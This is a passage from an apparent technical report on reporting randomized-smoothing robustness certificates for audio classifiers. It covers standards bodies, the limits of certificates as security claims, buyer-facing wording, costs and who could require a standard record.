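Randomized smoothing does not fit neatly into either part. Part 2 lists solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. The Part 3 draft calls methods that estimate failure probabilities by sampling "not sound", meaning they give no guarantee. Smoothing uses sampling, but it produces a proof that holds with a stated probability. An author who cites either part should explain this, or a reader may mistake the certificate for a deterministic proof or an ordinary test.

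The Part 3 draft suggests measuring adversarial robustness by how often a network fails when an attack can change the input by up to a fixed amount. It does not require the author to name the norm, and testing with attacks cannot replace a certificate.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides common terms for an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and includes randomized smoothing among the defences. Authors can use these terms in the attacker field of the record, but the taxonomy is not a reporting form.

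The NeurIPS conference requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper, covering experimental details, computing resources and error bars. Under its guidelines, authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Following that guideline would have made clear what the ± values in the Park study mean. But an author could complete the whole checklist without stating which vector received the noise.

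In the European Union, standards for the AI Act are still in preparation. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, companies with certain high-risk systems could use the planned standards to obtain a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would presume the systems meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN's draft on cybersecurity, *Artificial intelligence* (2026, prEN 18282), went out for comment in May. Its scope includes adversarial examples, and CEN promises objective criteria for judging technical solutions.

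A separate project on robustness began on 4 August 2026 as Part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* of DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but DIN now describes that part's subject as transparency. Part 5 is the project to follow for researchers who want the record's fields in a European robustness standard, and it is still early enough to include them.

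### Why a certificate is not the same as security

Even a complete record can mislead if the people who rely on the system misunderstand the claim. Papers often describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues argue that this is accurate only when the original prediction is correct, which people can check on a test set but not in deployment. In general, the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the system assigns to a different class. If the original prediction is wrong, the system may classify that input correctly.

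A recording that someone has already attacked can still receive a certificate. Suppose a clean clip lies 0.04 from the boundary of a linear classifier. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and 10,000 copies, CERTIFY typically returns a radius of about 0.038. An attacker then moves the clip by 0.10, straight across the boundary. The clip is now 0.06 from the boundary on the wrong side, and CERTIFY typically returns the wrong class with a radius of about 0.055. The first certificate was correct, because it covered only changes smaller than 0.038. But the attacked clip has the larger radius, so a reader cannot detect the attack from the radius.

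Cullen and colleagues also worry that an organisation may hear "guaranteed" as "secure" and decide it needs no other protection. They compare this to differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data, where a formal guarantee can serve as advertising while giving only the appearance of a benefit.

Cullen and colleagues address the objection that a limited guarantee is still better than none. They accept that a certificate can improve security, but argue that its presentation may undo the benefit, because users who feel protected may neglect other defences and further improvements to the model. They also address the objection that certificates are for technical users at this stage, replying that people without a technical background also make decisions based on the results.

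Their mathematical point is correct, but their claim about users is a prediction. They present no study of how people interpret certificates, and they call for research on it.

A certificate's value depends mostly on whether anything limits the size of the change. Suppose the pump monitor certifies a received recording to a radius $R$. If interference changed the recording by less than $R$, the original is also inside the ball, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same answer. An engineer can measure the interference on the cable and check whether it stays below $R$. An intruder who can edit the files has no reason to stay below $R$, so the certificate offers little protection against them.

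Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only information a user can reliably act on. The pump monitor could send uncertified recordings to an engineer, provided the factory also investigates some certified ones, because their predictions may be wrong too.

They also recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access, since an attacker who knows the radius can skip the region where no attack can succeed. Publishing results for every input in a public test set carries little risk, even though it seems to conflict with this advice, because anyone who has the model can calculate those radii. Returning a radius with every live answer would help an attacker more, so a deployed system should not do this for untrusted users.

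### Wording for people who will rely on the system

Suppose a buyer reads that a keyword spotter has 92.1% certified accuracy and a median radius of 0.064. The 92.1% includes clips with any positive radius, and the published results guarantee only that 46% of clips reach 0.064. The buyer could easily conclude that 92.1% of clips have that radius, so an author writing for buyers should give the certified accuracy at one stated radius.

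Describing the system as "robust to noise" would also be misleading, because it would suggest that the system works in a busy street. The certified radius of 0.064 is about 66 dB below the clip, while the background noise in the voice anti-spoofing tests of Kushnir and colleagues was 15 to 30 dB below the speech. That noise had roughly 60 to 350 times the amplitude of the certified perturbation, so "robust to very weak interference" is more accurate.

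A description for a buyer could read:

> In tests on one-second recordings, the system named the right word and had a certificate against very weak interference (less than about one two-thousandth of the recording's level) in at least 46 of every 100 cases. Interference within that limit cannot change the system's majority answer, although for each recording there is a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 that we calculated the limit too high. The certificate does not cover ordinary background noise, echoes or audio compression. In use, an answer with a certificate can still be wrong.

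This version sounds less impressive than "certifiably robust", but a buyer can compare the limit with the interference at their own site. If the deployed system uses fewer noisy copies than the test did, the description should also include how often the system gives no answer.

### What a standard would cost

The record's 13 fields fit in a table of about half a page, which an author can put in an appendix. The results for individual inputs belong in a separate file. NeurIPS already excludes its checklist from the page limit, and other conferences could do the same for this table.

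Requiring a minimum number of noisy copies would take much more computation. The Speech Commands waveform results in the Park study, which covered three networks and four noise levels, took about 615 million network passes. Using 100,000 copies for each certificate would have taken about 6.1 billion passes and raised the radius ceiling by only 19%. Even a minimum of 10,000 copies could rule out work on large language models, such as Li's traffic detectors, which used 200. A standard should therefore require authors to report how many copies they used but let them choose the number.

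Independent testing also costs money. Ladner and colleagues describe the high cost of running every competition entry on rented computers. They published their evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers first.

A more serious risk is that people take a completed form as proof of quality. A classifier that gives every input the same label gets a certificate everywhere, and its author could fill in every field honestly. Cullen and colleagues use a similar example, and also suggest that recording certificates may be enough for smaller organisations to satisfy an auditor. An auditor who accepts the form without checking the accuracy or the radius could approve a useless system.

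### Who could require the record

Conferences are the easiest place to start, because they can ask for the record whenever a paper reports a certified radius. Standards bodies work more slowly but can reach commercial systems. The table shows what different groups could check.

| Who | How to require it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Conference organisers and reviewers | A standard appendix and a file of vote counts | Missing fields, radii recomputed from the votes, and the share at the ceiling |
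| Competition organisers | A separate track for smoothing | New certificates on their own computers, using seeds that they choose |
| Standards bodies and assessors | Required documentation for systems that claim certified robustness | Whether the certificate matches the threat, and whether the deployed system matches the tested one |
| Buyers | A condition in the contract | Interference at their own site, recording levels, and how often the system gives no answer |

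Checks that run the network can use a sample of certificates instead of repeating the whole study. If 5% of the certificates in a file were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false certificate about 95% of the time. For one Speech Commands network at one noise level, recertifying 60 clips takes about 1.2% of the original computation.
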